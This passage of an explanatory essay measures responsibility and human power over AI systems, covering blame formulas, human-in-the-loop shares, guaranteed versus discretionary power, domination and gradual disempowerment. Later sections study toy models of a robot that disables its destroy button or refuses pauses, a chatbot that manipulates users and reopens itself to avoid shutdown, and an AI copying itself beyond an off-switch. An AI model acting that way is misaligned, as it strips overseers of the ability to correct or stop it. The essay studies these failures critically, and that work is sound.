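Friedenberg and Halpern therefore ask what the group could have done together, and at what cost. In simplified form, its degree of blame is

(reduction in the probability of the bad outcome) × (N − extra cost) / N

where N determines how much cost counts as an excuse, and the group's best alternative sets the figure. Suppose the fishermen could have installed sensors that lowered the chance of collapse from 99% to 19%, at an extra cost of 25 when N is 100. The group's degree of blame is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If the fishermen had no common language and could not have organized anything, it would be close to 0.

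They divide the group's blame among its members using the *Shapley value*, which averages how much each member adds to the blame of every possible subgroup. They show that it is the only method that distributes all the blame, doesn't depend on people's names, and never gives someone less blame for contributing more. In one of their examples, five members of a seven-person committee vote no and a useful bill fails. Under one set of beliefs about how the others would vote and respond to pressure, the committee's blame is 0.39 and one no-voter's share is 0.073. If that member could have changed her vote at a quarter of the cost, her share would be 0.12. With the original cost and beliefs, a member who voted yes still gets 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others.

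But the division doesn't fix the problem that motivated it. If the 100 fishermen are all alike, none can have a share above 1/100, so each is again almost blameless. Only the group's figure shows that something went wrong. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher David Cooper, who compared some collective failures to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients rather than any one of them.

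Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, take a stricter line. They want to prevent "dodging", in which people reduce their responsibility by pointing to what others would probably have done. Their model is a tree of choices in order, with probabilities for chance events but none for other people's decisions. They then offer four measures of how much a choice contributed to a bad outcome:

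- how much it raised the probability that was already certain to remain, even if everything else went well
- how much it raised the worst-case probability that the person could still ensure
- the most it could have worsened the best achievable probability in any one scenario (*risk*)
- how far that risk exceeded the smallest risk available (*negligence*)

In an 11–0 vote for a bad option over a good one, the first two measures give each voter 0, because one vote neither guarantees the result nor could have prevented it in the worst case. The last two give each voter 1, because each vote might have been the deciding one, for all the voter knew. Chockler and Halpern's 1/6 is in between. The results differ because the measures treat the other ten votes differently, and no further facts about the election would resolve the difference.

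The approach is useful for assessing decisions to wait. Suppose an operator sees a machine misbehave and could stop it now, but delays, with a 90% chance of getting another opportunity. The operator gets that opportunity and stops the machine in time. All four measures still assign the operator a responsibility of 0.1 for taking a 10% risk, whereas a but-for test assigns none because no harm occurred.

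But measures that don't use probabilities for other agents' choices can fail to guide decisions. Imagine a hospital deciding whether to use a diagnostic AI system. In one scenario the system's decision kills a patient, and in another it saves a patient who would otherwise have died. If the system's decisions count as another agent's choices, neither scenario gets a probability, and the hospital risks a death whether or not it uses the system. The hospital is then fully responsible under the risk measure whatever it does, and not responsible at all under the negligence measure. Neither measure helps it choose, although evidence that the system makes fewer mistakes than doctors should surely affect the choice. Heitzig and Hiller conclude that no measure they tested is clearly the best.

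Responsibility becomes harder to assign when agents act many times and each sees only part of the situation. Triantafyllou and Singla (2022) study this case in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They argue that assigning responsibility should take into account how many actual causes an agent takes part in and whether it can manipulate its own degree of responsibility. The voting formula shows why manipulation is a concern. An AI system that casts a deciding vote has a degree of 1. If its developer replaces it with enough copies to produce an 11–0 result, each copy has a degree of only 1/6, although the developer now has more influence. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) search the tree of possible decisions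 for causes and then apply Chockler and Halpern's method to them.

### How much of the decision was the human's?

A designer who has to decide what role to give a human operator can't wait for an accident and then count the changes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, argue that 1/(1 + k) has limited value here because it concerns one known set of actions, whereas design depends on averages over many uncertain events. They propose a measure of the human's share in the decisions of a human-machine system:

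share = H(Z | everything the machine sensed, concluded and chose) / H(Z)

Z is the action the system carries out, and H is entropy again. The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows everything the machine did. If the human makes the final decision X after seeing only the machine's recommendation Y, this becomes

share = H(X|Y) / H(X) = 1 − I(X;Y) / H(X)

For example, a machine in a factory might recommend rejecting half of the items, while a less accurate inspector has the final say. If the inspector always follows the recommendation, knowing Y removes all uncertainty about X, and the inspector's share is 0%. If the inspector departs from the recommendation at random for one item in 100, the share is 8%, and for one item in ten, it is 47%. If the inspector ignores the machine and tosses a coin, the share is 100%.

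Douer and Meyer calculate what the human's share would be if people used such advice as well as possible. They measure accuracy by *sensitivity*, the distance between the average good item and the average bad one in units of the random variation in what a detector observes. When the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human and both have the same priorities, the human's share falls below 20%. Their main application is weapons that find and classify targets. They compare a "human in the loop", who must approve each attack, with a "human on the loop", who can only abort one. If timing is ignored, the two can have the same share, because the same information flows between the human and the machine. They conclude that a rule requiring a human in the loop doesn't ensure that the human contributes anything.

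The share behaves oddly when the human and the machine are both good at the task. If both always recognize a defective item, they always agree, and the inspector's share is 0% even if the inspector never looks at the machine's recommendation. The machine's share given the inspector's decision, calculated the same way, is also 0%. The measure counts agreement as the machine's contribution. Measures of influence based on observation had the same problem in the radio forecast example.

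### Measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested how people behave with such advice. Sixty students played quality inspectors who judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green square showed how a classification system had classified the item. For half of the students, the heights of defective and intact items overlapped a lot, so they had trouble telling them apart on their own. Each student worked with two systems, one that caught 69% of defects and a more accurate one that caught 87%. Afterwards they rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

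| Student's judgment | System | Share with the best use of advice | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The students' sense of how much they contributed matched their behaviour fairly well. They felt they contributed less when the system was accurate, and they did. Only the second row departs from the model's predictions. There, students with weak judgment overruled the accurate system far more often than they should have. Their sensitivity with the system was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so they would have done better by following it. Their larger share consisted partly of added mistakes, which is a good reason not to treat a high share as a goal.

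These results come from students playing for points, with nobody at risk. The students were asked how much they had relied on the system, not whether they would feel guilty about a mistake. Someone who approved a fatal error might feel fully responsible even with a share near 0%. Most of the effect on how much the students felt they had contributed didn't come through their actual contribution, and the largest influence was how good they thought the system was. An AI system that seems more capable than it is could therefore make people feel less responsible than they are.

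### Rubber stamps and unused vetoes

The measures differ most when a person has the final say but hardly uses it. In the next table, an AI system recommends a harmful action and the action goes ahead. Empowerment is what the human could still have determined at that moment. The share is an average over many decisions in which the system recommends acting half the time. The last row uses the earlier lamp example.

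| Arrangement | Human's empowerment | Degree of responsibility | Human's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action needs the human's approval, which they always give | 1 bit | 1 | 0% |
| The action goes ahead unless the human vetoes it, which they never do | 1 bit | 1 | 0% |
| Either of two reviewers can approve it, and both always do | 0 bits | 1/2 | 0% |
| The system ignores the human's answer | 0 bits | 0 | 0% |
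| The human ignores the system and tosses a coin | 1 bit | 1 | 100% |
| Human and AI system set the lamp by secret coin tosses | 0 bits | 1 | 100% |

Empowerment can't distinguish the first row from the fifth, although the AI system in effect makes every decision in one and none in the other. The share makes this difference obvious. The degree of responsibility also links a particular outcome to the people whose choices it depended on, which empowerment does not do. An organization needs that link to learn from a failure or to compensate a victim.

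Each number can also mislead. By the but-for test, a clerk who approves 500 recommendations a day without time to read them is fully responsible for every one. Douer and Meyer warn that such people can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame when a system fails. An employer could add a clerk for that purpose. The share would reveal this by giving the clerk 0%. But it also gives 0% to a vigilant supervisor who reads every recommendation and would veto a bad one, if no bad one has come up yet. Without any vetoes on record, we can't tell whether the supervisor was paying attention.

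In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) base their account of control on whether the outcome would have been different if there had been a good reason for it to be. They borrow "guidance control" from the free will debate and set two conditions. The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The *tracing* condition requires that one can always trace an outcome to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

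Tracking resembles the but-for test, but it varies people's reasons instead of their button presses. The vigilant supervisor helps a system meet this condition because the supervisor would veto an action if there were a good reason to stop it. The hurried clerk doesn't, because the clerk would approve any recommendation. Tracing an outcome to a person's signature, such as the clerk's, is worth little unless that person understood what the system could do and knew that they would answer for it. In the clerk's case, it is probably better to trace the outcome to the manager who set the quota of 500.

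Tracking has no numerical measure, but an organization can test part of it. Airport security services insert pictures of fake weapons into the images that baggage screeners see, and count how many the screeners catch. An organization could plant bad recommendations among an AI system's real ones in the same way. A reviewer who catches 95 of 100 has a working veto, even if they have never used it on a real case, while one who catches only 5 provides little check on the system.

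This test works only for mistakes that a human can recognize. The students with weak judgment had full authority over an accurate system and made its results worse. When a system is much better at a task than its reviewer, its responsiveness to human reasons has to come mainly from how its developers built it rather than from the reviewer. The two conditions also leave open whose reasons should prevail when a system's designers and the people who deploy it disagree.

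## Human power that is guaranteed and human power at an AI system's discretion

A reviewer who would spot every bad recommendation still has no veto if the AI system can ignore the reviewer's decision. The same problem arises with the staircase lamp when the AI system moves second. The human sets the bottom switch, and the AI system sees its position before setting the top one. The AI system has four possible rules for choosing its setting in response to the human's.

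| AI system's rule | What the lamp does | Human's empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose 0 | Follows the human's switch | 1 bit |
| Always choose 1 | Does the reverse | 1 bit |
| Copy the human's position | Stays off | 0 bits |
| Choose the opposite position | Stays on | 0 bits |

The human has 1 bit of empowerment if the AI system leaves its switch alone, and 0 bits if the system uses its switch to keep the lamp on. The wiring and the actions available to each side are the same in every row.

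Let E(π) be the human's empowerment when the AI system follows policy π, let Π be the set of policies it might adopt, and let b(π) be the probability that someone assigns to each of them. Then

present power = E(π) under the policy the AI system follows now

guaranteed power = min over π in Π of E(π)

expected power = sum over π in Π of b(π) · E(π)

*Power at discretion* is present power minus guaranteed power. While the AI system leaves its switch at 0, the human has 1 bit of present power and no guaranteed power, so the whole bit is at the AI system's discretion.

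If the human thinks there is a 90% chance that the AI system will leave its switch at 0 and a 10% chance that it will keep the lamp on, their expected power is 0.9 bits, provided they find out which policy they face before they act. If they don't, the 10% chance acts as noise, and the capacity of the resulting channel is only 0.76 bits.

Guaranteed power depends on which policies are in Π. A padlock that holds the AI system's switch at 0 leaves only the first rule in Π, which raises guaranteed human power to 1 bit. Present human power is 1 bit with or without the padlock.

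### What a person can force

Game theorists have a yes-or-no version of guaranteed power. Kroupa and Teheux (2014), in *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power*, explain that a coalition (any group of players, even a group of one) is *α-effective* for a set of outcomes X if its members can choose a joint strategy that keeps the outcome in X whatever everyone else does. They also give a version with degrees. If f rates each outcome from 0 to 1, the coalition's effectivity is

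max over its own strategies of [min over the others' strategies of f(outcome)]

If f is the brightness of a room, for example, this is the brightness that the coalition can be sure of.

*β-effectivity* reverses the order, so the coalition chooses after the others. A coalition is β-effective for X if, for every strategy the others might choose, it has a reply that puts the outcome in X. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) describes a solution concept with this order, in which the others choose the strategy that punishes the coalition most and the coalition then responds as well as it can.

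The two notions differ when the human and the AI system set their switches at the same moment. The human can't guarantee that the lamp comes on, because either position might be wrong. But for each position of the AI system's switch, some position of the human's turns the lamp on. The human is therefore β-effective for "on" and for "off", but α-effective for neither. Guaranteed power in bits follows the β order, because it uses the human's best response to the AI system's policy. If Π contains only the two fixed positions, the minimum is 1 bit, although the human can't use that bit without learning where the AI system's switch is. Adding the secret coin toss to Π lowers the minimum to 0.

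When the AI system moves second, the human isn't even β-effective, because no position turns the lamp off if the AI system always chooses the opposite one. *An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle* (2017) defines a game as *determined* if, for every set of outcomes, either one player can enforce it or the other can enforce its complement. This game is determined because the AI system can force either outcome. With simultaneous moves, the game isn't determined, because neither player can force either outcome.

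Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, sorts a coalition's position by whether the coalition can force a statement to be true, force it to be false, do either, or do neither. The table applies these four categories to the statement "the lamp is on" and adds two kinds of wiring. In parallel wiring, either switch can turn the lamp on by itself, while in series wiring both have to be on.

| Arrangement | What the human can force | Wang's term | Human's lowest empowerment under any AI policy |
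|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase wiring, AI's switch padlocked | On or off | Full control | 1 bit |
| Parallel wiring | On only | Positive determination | 0 bits |
| Series wiring | Off only | Adverse determination | 0 bits |
| Staircase wiring, AI moves second | Neither | Full inability | 0 bits |

The last column gives 0 bits for both an emergency stop and a dead button. In series wiring, the AI system can reduce the human to 0 bits by switching the lamp off itself, since the human's switch then makes no difference. But the human can still make sure that the lamp is off, which is the guarantee people want for a dangerous machine. The two approaches agree better when a person can force several outcomes, because someone who can force any one of k mutually exclusive outcomes has at least log₂ k bits under every AI policy.

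Wang suggests that a secure sandbox should leave an AI system fully unable to determine critical safety variables, arguing that a system that can't force a breach might still be able to *prevent* one and use that ability as leverage. This requirement seems too strong for a system whose job is to guard something, since a guard has to be able to prevent breaches. The requirement also doesn't ensure that people have control. If humans have full control over something, the AI system is fully unable to determine it, but the reverse doesn't hold, because with simultaneous lamp switches both sides are fully unable to determine the outcome.

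α-effectivity also overlooks power at discretion, as an example from Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026), in *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers*, makes clear. Two robots control a warehouse gate. The senior robot can open it, close it or delegate, and the junior robot's command counts only if the senior one delegates. Put an AI system in the senior role and a human in the junior one. The human can force nothing, and this remains true if the delegation circuit breaks and the gate simply closes. A human who decides about the gate every day by the AI system's leave therefore has the same α-effectivity as a human with a dead button. The paper distinguishes the two cases by *actual powers*, the exact sets of outcomes that a player's actions leave open. Only with a working circuit does the senior player have an action that leaves both outcomes to the other.

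Formal languages can describe what a group can guarantee over longer periods. *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (Pauly, 1999) introduced a logic with a symbol for "coalition C can guarantee that φ", where φ is any statement about the next state. *Model Theory and Proof Theory of Coalgebraic Predicate Logic* (2017) treats this coalition logic as essentially the next-step part of *alternating-time temporal logic*, which can also describe what a coalition can bring about eventually or maintain forever. The difference matters for an off-switch, because "the engineers can stop the machine at the next step" may be true today even if the machine could cut the switch's wire tonight. A stronger requirement is that the engineers can ensure they will still be able to stop the machine at every later moment.

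A proof of that requirement would cover only the actions in the model. If the designer's list of what the AI system can do leaves out copying itself to another computer, the calculated minimum is too high, and the logic does not reveal the error.

### The kind master

Why should anyone care about what an AI system could do, if it isn't going to do it? The philosopher Philip Pettit gives an answer that has nothing to do with machines. In the 1996 definition that *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes and applies to AI, one party *dominates* another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other could make. The argument about a kind master runs roughly like this:

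- A kind master never interferes with a slave, but could do so at any time without punishment.
- The slave can therefore do what they want only as long as the master continues to allow it.
- Someone who can act only by another's leave isn't free.
- So the slave of a kind master isn't free.

The first premise describes the master's position, and the second follows from it. The dispute is about whether being able to act only with someone's permission in itself makes a person unfree. On the rival view, only interference makes people less free, so its defenders have to say that a slave whose master doesn't interfere is as free as anyone else whom nobody stops. Pettit's readers usually find this hard to accept.

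The AI system that leaves the lamp switch alone is in the master's position if it could take over the lamp without consequences for itself or whoever runs it. Pettit's remedy is "antipower", a reciprocal power over those who govern one's life. People would have some antipower if they could fine the developer or cut off the system's electricity. The developer may also dominate the system's users, because an obedient AI system leaves them at the discretion of whoever can retrain it.

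One objection is that if the mere ability to interfere counts as domination, everyone is always dominated, since any five of your neighbours could overpower you tonight. Pettit can reply that the neighbours could not do it with impunity, because the police would come. But the police are also people who could decide not to come, so Pettit eventually has to rely on how unlikely it is that so many people would join in.

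This leads to the objection that probability should count. *Digital Domination* cites Ian Carter, among others, for arguments in favour of non-interference, and this view can explain much of what seems wrong with the kind master. A slave usually has to act in ways that keep the master kind. Suppose a person can criticize the AI system or keep quiet, and can then turn the lamp on or off, which makes four combinations, or 2 bits. If the AI system keeps the lamp on whenever someone has criticized it, only three combinations remain, or 1.58 bits. The AI system never interferes with a person who never criticizes it, but that person's empowerment is still lower. Present power therefore already includes the effect of a threat, provided the calculation covers the whole sequence of actions.

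The remaining case is a master who would stay kind whatever the slave did. The only question is how likely the master's character is to change. Long acquaintance is some evidence about this for a person, but it is weaker evidence for an AI system, because an update can replace the policy that produced the system's good record.

When one AI system serves many people, their losses also happen together. Suppose 1,000 people each share a lamp with a different partner, and each partner has a 1% chance of taking over. About ten people will lose control of their lamps. If one AI system runs all the lamps and has the same 1% chance of taking over, either everyone loses control or nobody does. Expected power is 0.99 bits per person in both cases, but if the single system takes over, nobody has a working switch with which to help the others. Probability seems a reasonable standard when people can get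 their lamps back tomorrow, but it is a poor one for losses that also take away the means of reversing them.

### A robot that controls its own off-switch

The robot in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acts to increase a long-term total of human power. Several toy models show how it would use its discretion, starting with how it would respond to commands that may be mistakes.

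Suppose a person wants either A or B, gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and discounts each step of delay by 1%. The robot first decides how many matching answers in a row it will require before acting, and the person must start over after a mismatch. If the robot acts on the first command, the person's capability to attain each goal is 0.891. If it asks once for confirmation, this rises to 0.964, but if it asks twice, it falls to 0.958. The robot therefore asks once. If the person made mistakes only 1% of the time, obeying at once would be very slightly better. A robot that maximized channel capacity would have no reason to ask in either case, because capacity is calculated without considering people's mistakes.

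The robot also makes binding commitments if it can. Suppose it intends to leave its lamp switch at 0, but the person thinks both positions are equally likely. The person can only guess, so each goal succeeds half the time, which counts as −1 bit on the paper's measure of individual power with ζ = 2. Once the robot commits to 0, the person has 1 bit. The paper proves that if a robot fully maximizes the total and faces one perfectly rational human, the best policy to commit to is the one it would have followed anyway.

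Commitment is the only behaviour here that can turn power at the robot's discretion into guaranteed power. In the paper's model, a commitment removes the robot's other actions, and so removes policies from Π, as the padlock did. The model assumes that commitments bind, but for software, someone else would have to control the means of undoing them. The robot also chooses what to commit to. In one variant, it has a few buttons and labels each with one of its own policies, choosing the labels that best cover what the human might want. The human is then guaranteed a choice, but only among policies the robot selected.

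In the most important model, a robot has a pause button and a destroy button, and can disable either. A human has y bits of power while the robot is active and helping, and x bits while it isn't. Each working button adds 1 bit because it gives the human one more choice. The robot expects the human to keep it paused for a fraction p of the time, and to destroy it with probability q at each step. The paper concludes that for most parameter values the robot disables the destroy button, because destruction is permanent, and leaves the pause button working unless p, q or y − x is too large. In a simulation with y = 100, x = 90 and a discount factor of 0.99, the robot allowed pausing but not destruction when p was below about 1/11 and q was not negligible.

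The figure of 1/11 is close to what a simple average would give, since the button adds 1 bit all the time and costs 10 bits while the robot is paused. But it appears to come from a slip in the proof. The robot's objective assigns y bits a penalty of 2^(−ξηy), where ξ and η are the parameters for aversion to inequality between people and over time. The proof uses y^(−ξη) instead. With the objective's own penalty and ξ and η both equal to 1, the robot prefers a working pause button to none only if

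γ_r · p · (2^(y−x) − 1) < 1

where γ_r is its discount. For 100 and 90 bits, p then has to be below about 1/1,000. If a step lasts a minute, the published figure means that the robot would put up with about two hours of pauses a day, and the corrected one means about a minute and a half. By the same correction, a robot that expected no pauses would leave the destroy button working only if the chance of someone pressing it were below about 1 in 400,000 per step.

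The corrected condition also implies that the more useful the robot makes itself, the less often people can stop it. The robot tolerates being paused up to 14% of the time if a pause reduces the human's power by 3 bits, but only 3% of the time at 5 bits and 0.1% at 10 bits.

Heitzig and Potham argued in 2025 that it isn't clear that refusing a pause is undesirable, since the robot would refuse only when doing so increased aggregate human power. That would be a good answer if the robot's forecasts were always right. But people need a pause button most when the robot is wrong about what is good for them, and a robot that calculates the button's value from its own mistaken model will leave out that benefit.

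*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests that the designer add to the robot's world model a chance that the robot will become *defunct* and do nothing, at a rate above 1 − γ_r, which is more than 1% per step if γ_r is 0.99. The designer can also add a small chance that the robot will become permanently *corrupt* and minimize human power. Suppose the robot could either give someone 10 bits of power that all depend on its help, or teach them skills that leave them with 6 bits with its help and 5 without. If the robot expects to keep working, it prefers to give the 10 bits. With ξ, η and ρ (the aversion to risk) all equal to 1 and a single moment to consider, it switches to teaching once the chance that it is defunct exceeds about 1.5%.

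The hedge replaces present power in the robot's objective with expected power, assigning most of the probability to the robot's own policy and a little to a passive or hostile one. This should make people less dependent on the robot. It is less clear whether the hedge would preserve the destroy button, and the paper doesn't recalculate that case. A robot that might turn hostile has a reason to let people keep the ability to destroy it. But in the model an active robot can disable both buttons, so people would have to press one before the corrupt robot disabled it.

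The human power that this robot produces is therefore guaranteed only where a binding commitment secures it. The paper's measure of a person's capability takes the robot's policy as given, and every later total builds on that measure. The person who can pause the robot has that ability because the robot has calculated that they will rarely use it.

### Obedience to a person who changes their mind

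An alternative to maximizing human power is to require obedience directly. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work out what this requires for one instruction, the order to shut down. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It can steer the conversation so that the user doesn't want to leave, and when the user closes the window, it can open a new one.

They define three properties:

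- *Obedience*: if the human requests a shutdown, the system and any other agents it has created shut down. Formally, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is the request and S = 0 is the shutdown.
- *Vigilance*: the human requests a shutdown whenever, given what they know, stopping has a higher expected value for them than continuing.
- *Caution*: the expected value of shutting down never falls below a neutral level, which they set at 0.

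The "do" in the formula means that obedience also covers requests the human would never have made. A system is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient, is cautious, and ensures that the human is vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that such a system leaves the human with an expected value of at least 0.

If an obedient system were not also cautious, it could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, so that even an attentive human would never have a reason to stop it. The robot with the pause button reached a similar position without aiming for it, because it was worth 10 bits.

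A designer might instead want a system that shuts down whenever that would be better for the human, whether or not the human asks. Carey and Everitt call this *shutdown alignment*. A chatbot can satisfy it while manipulating the user and then doing the opposite of what they request, if it has worked out what they really value. Carey and Everitt show the problem with a test from Alexander Turner called *non-obstruction*. A system passes if, after a change in the human's values and the resulting change in their behaviour, the human would still do at least as well with the system as with it shut down. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, the manipulative chatbot would give them a value of −1, compared with 0 for shutting it down. Carey and Everitt prove that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it passes this test for every change that leaves the human vigilant.

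These conditions are demanding because vigilance has to hold with certainty. But they still permit a system that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, since a vigilant human would let it continue. Carey and Everitt's algorithm for producing an instructable system requires knowledge of the human's true values to check for vigilance and caution, a difficulty they acknowledge. Someone with that knowledge could simply build a system that maximized those values, and instructions would be mostly unnecessary.

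Non-obstruction considers different human goals while holding the AI system's policy fixed. Testing whether human power is guaranteed requires holding the goals fixed and varying the policy. Even a perfectly obedient system therefore leaves people's power at discretion if someone can retrain it. The shutdown model can represent a firmer kind of power because it separates the system's decision to obey from the shutdown itself. A plug that cuts the power whatever the system decides would make a shutdown request work under every later policy, unless the system had already copied itself elsewhere.

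Developers also have to decide how far to rely on a model's conduct. Suppose a company finds in internal tests that a new model doesn't reliably stay within its authorized scope, and so shelves the planned release. Because the model can leave that scope, staying within it is at the model's discretion, and the tests measure how often it does so. But the release needs the company's consent. The company therefore has a veto over the release, like the human's switch in series wiring, though this veto gives it no control over what the model does during the tests.

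### Institutions that need people

Much of the power that ordinary people have over large institutions is also a veto. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If enough of them refuse, the institution stops, so it has a reason to keep them fairly content. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that institutions serve people partly because of this need, and that AI systems could remove it. In terms of the lamp, society is wired in series, and AI labour adds a second path for the current that bypasses the human's switch. A strike would then no longer stop production, and a government that collected its taxes from automated firms would have less to fear from its citizens.

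People could lose influence even if no AI system is hostile and no one repeals a right. The paper holds that this loss doesn't require a single transformative advance either. People would keep the right to vote, but officials would depend less on voters' cooperation between elections.

People's present power can keep rising while the power they would have without an AI system falls. Suppose a town's engineers run the water supply by hand and have 3 bits of control over it. An AI system takes over the routine work, and the engineers now have 5 bits because they can ask for things that were once too complicated. Some years later, the town removes the manual valves, and the last engineer who could use them retires. The AI system has improved, so the town now has 6 bits, but it would have 0 without the system. Yearly measurements of present power would record the rise from 3 to 6 bits but not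 the loss of manual control.

Institutions also serve people they don't need. Most rich countries support pensioners, who no longer work, so need is not the only thing that matters. But pensioners vote and have working relatives, and today's taxpayers expect to be old one day, so support for pensioners is weak evidence of how institutions would treat a population in which hardly anyone works.

Another reply is that people could live on income from shares in automated companies instead of selling their labour. But ownership is power at the discretion of whoever enforces it. Courts and police do that now, and they are among the institutions in question. Keeping enforcement in human hands would help, and it is a narrower and more practical aim than keeping every job.

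*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios in which humans gradually lose power for assuming, openly or not, that AI progress continues without interruption in the meantime. That assumption does need a defence, because institutions that decay badly enough may no longer be able to build data centres or keep the electricity on, and progress would then slow down before people had lost everything. But this objection is strongest against scenarios that end in collapse. The institutions in *Gradual Disempowerment* could keep working very well while ceasing to serve people.

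*Gradual Disempowerment* calls for more research and data, regulation and international coordination, and ways to strengthen human influence. Some of that data would be easy to collect. For example, the town could keep its manual valves and run the water supply without the AI system one day a year. This would show what people can still do if the system stops helping, but not what they could do if it worked against them.
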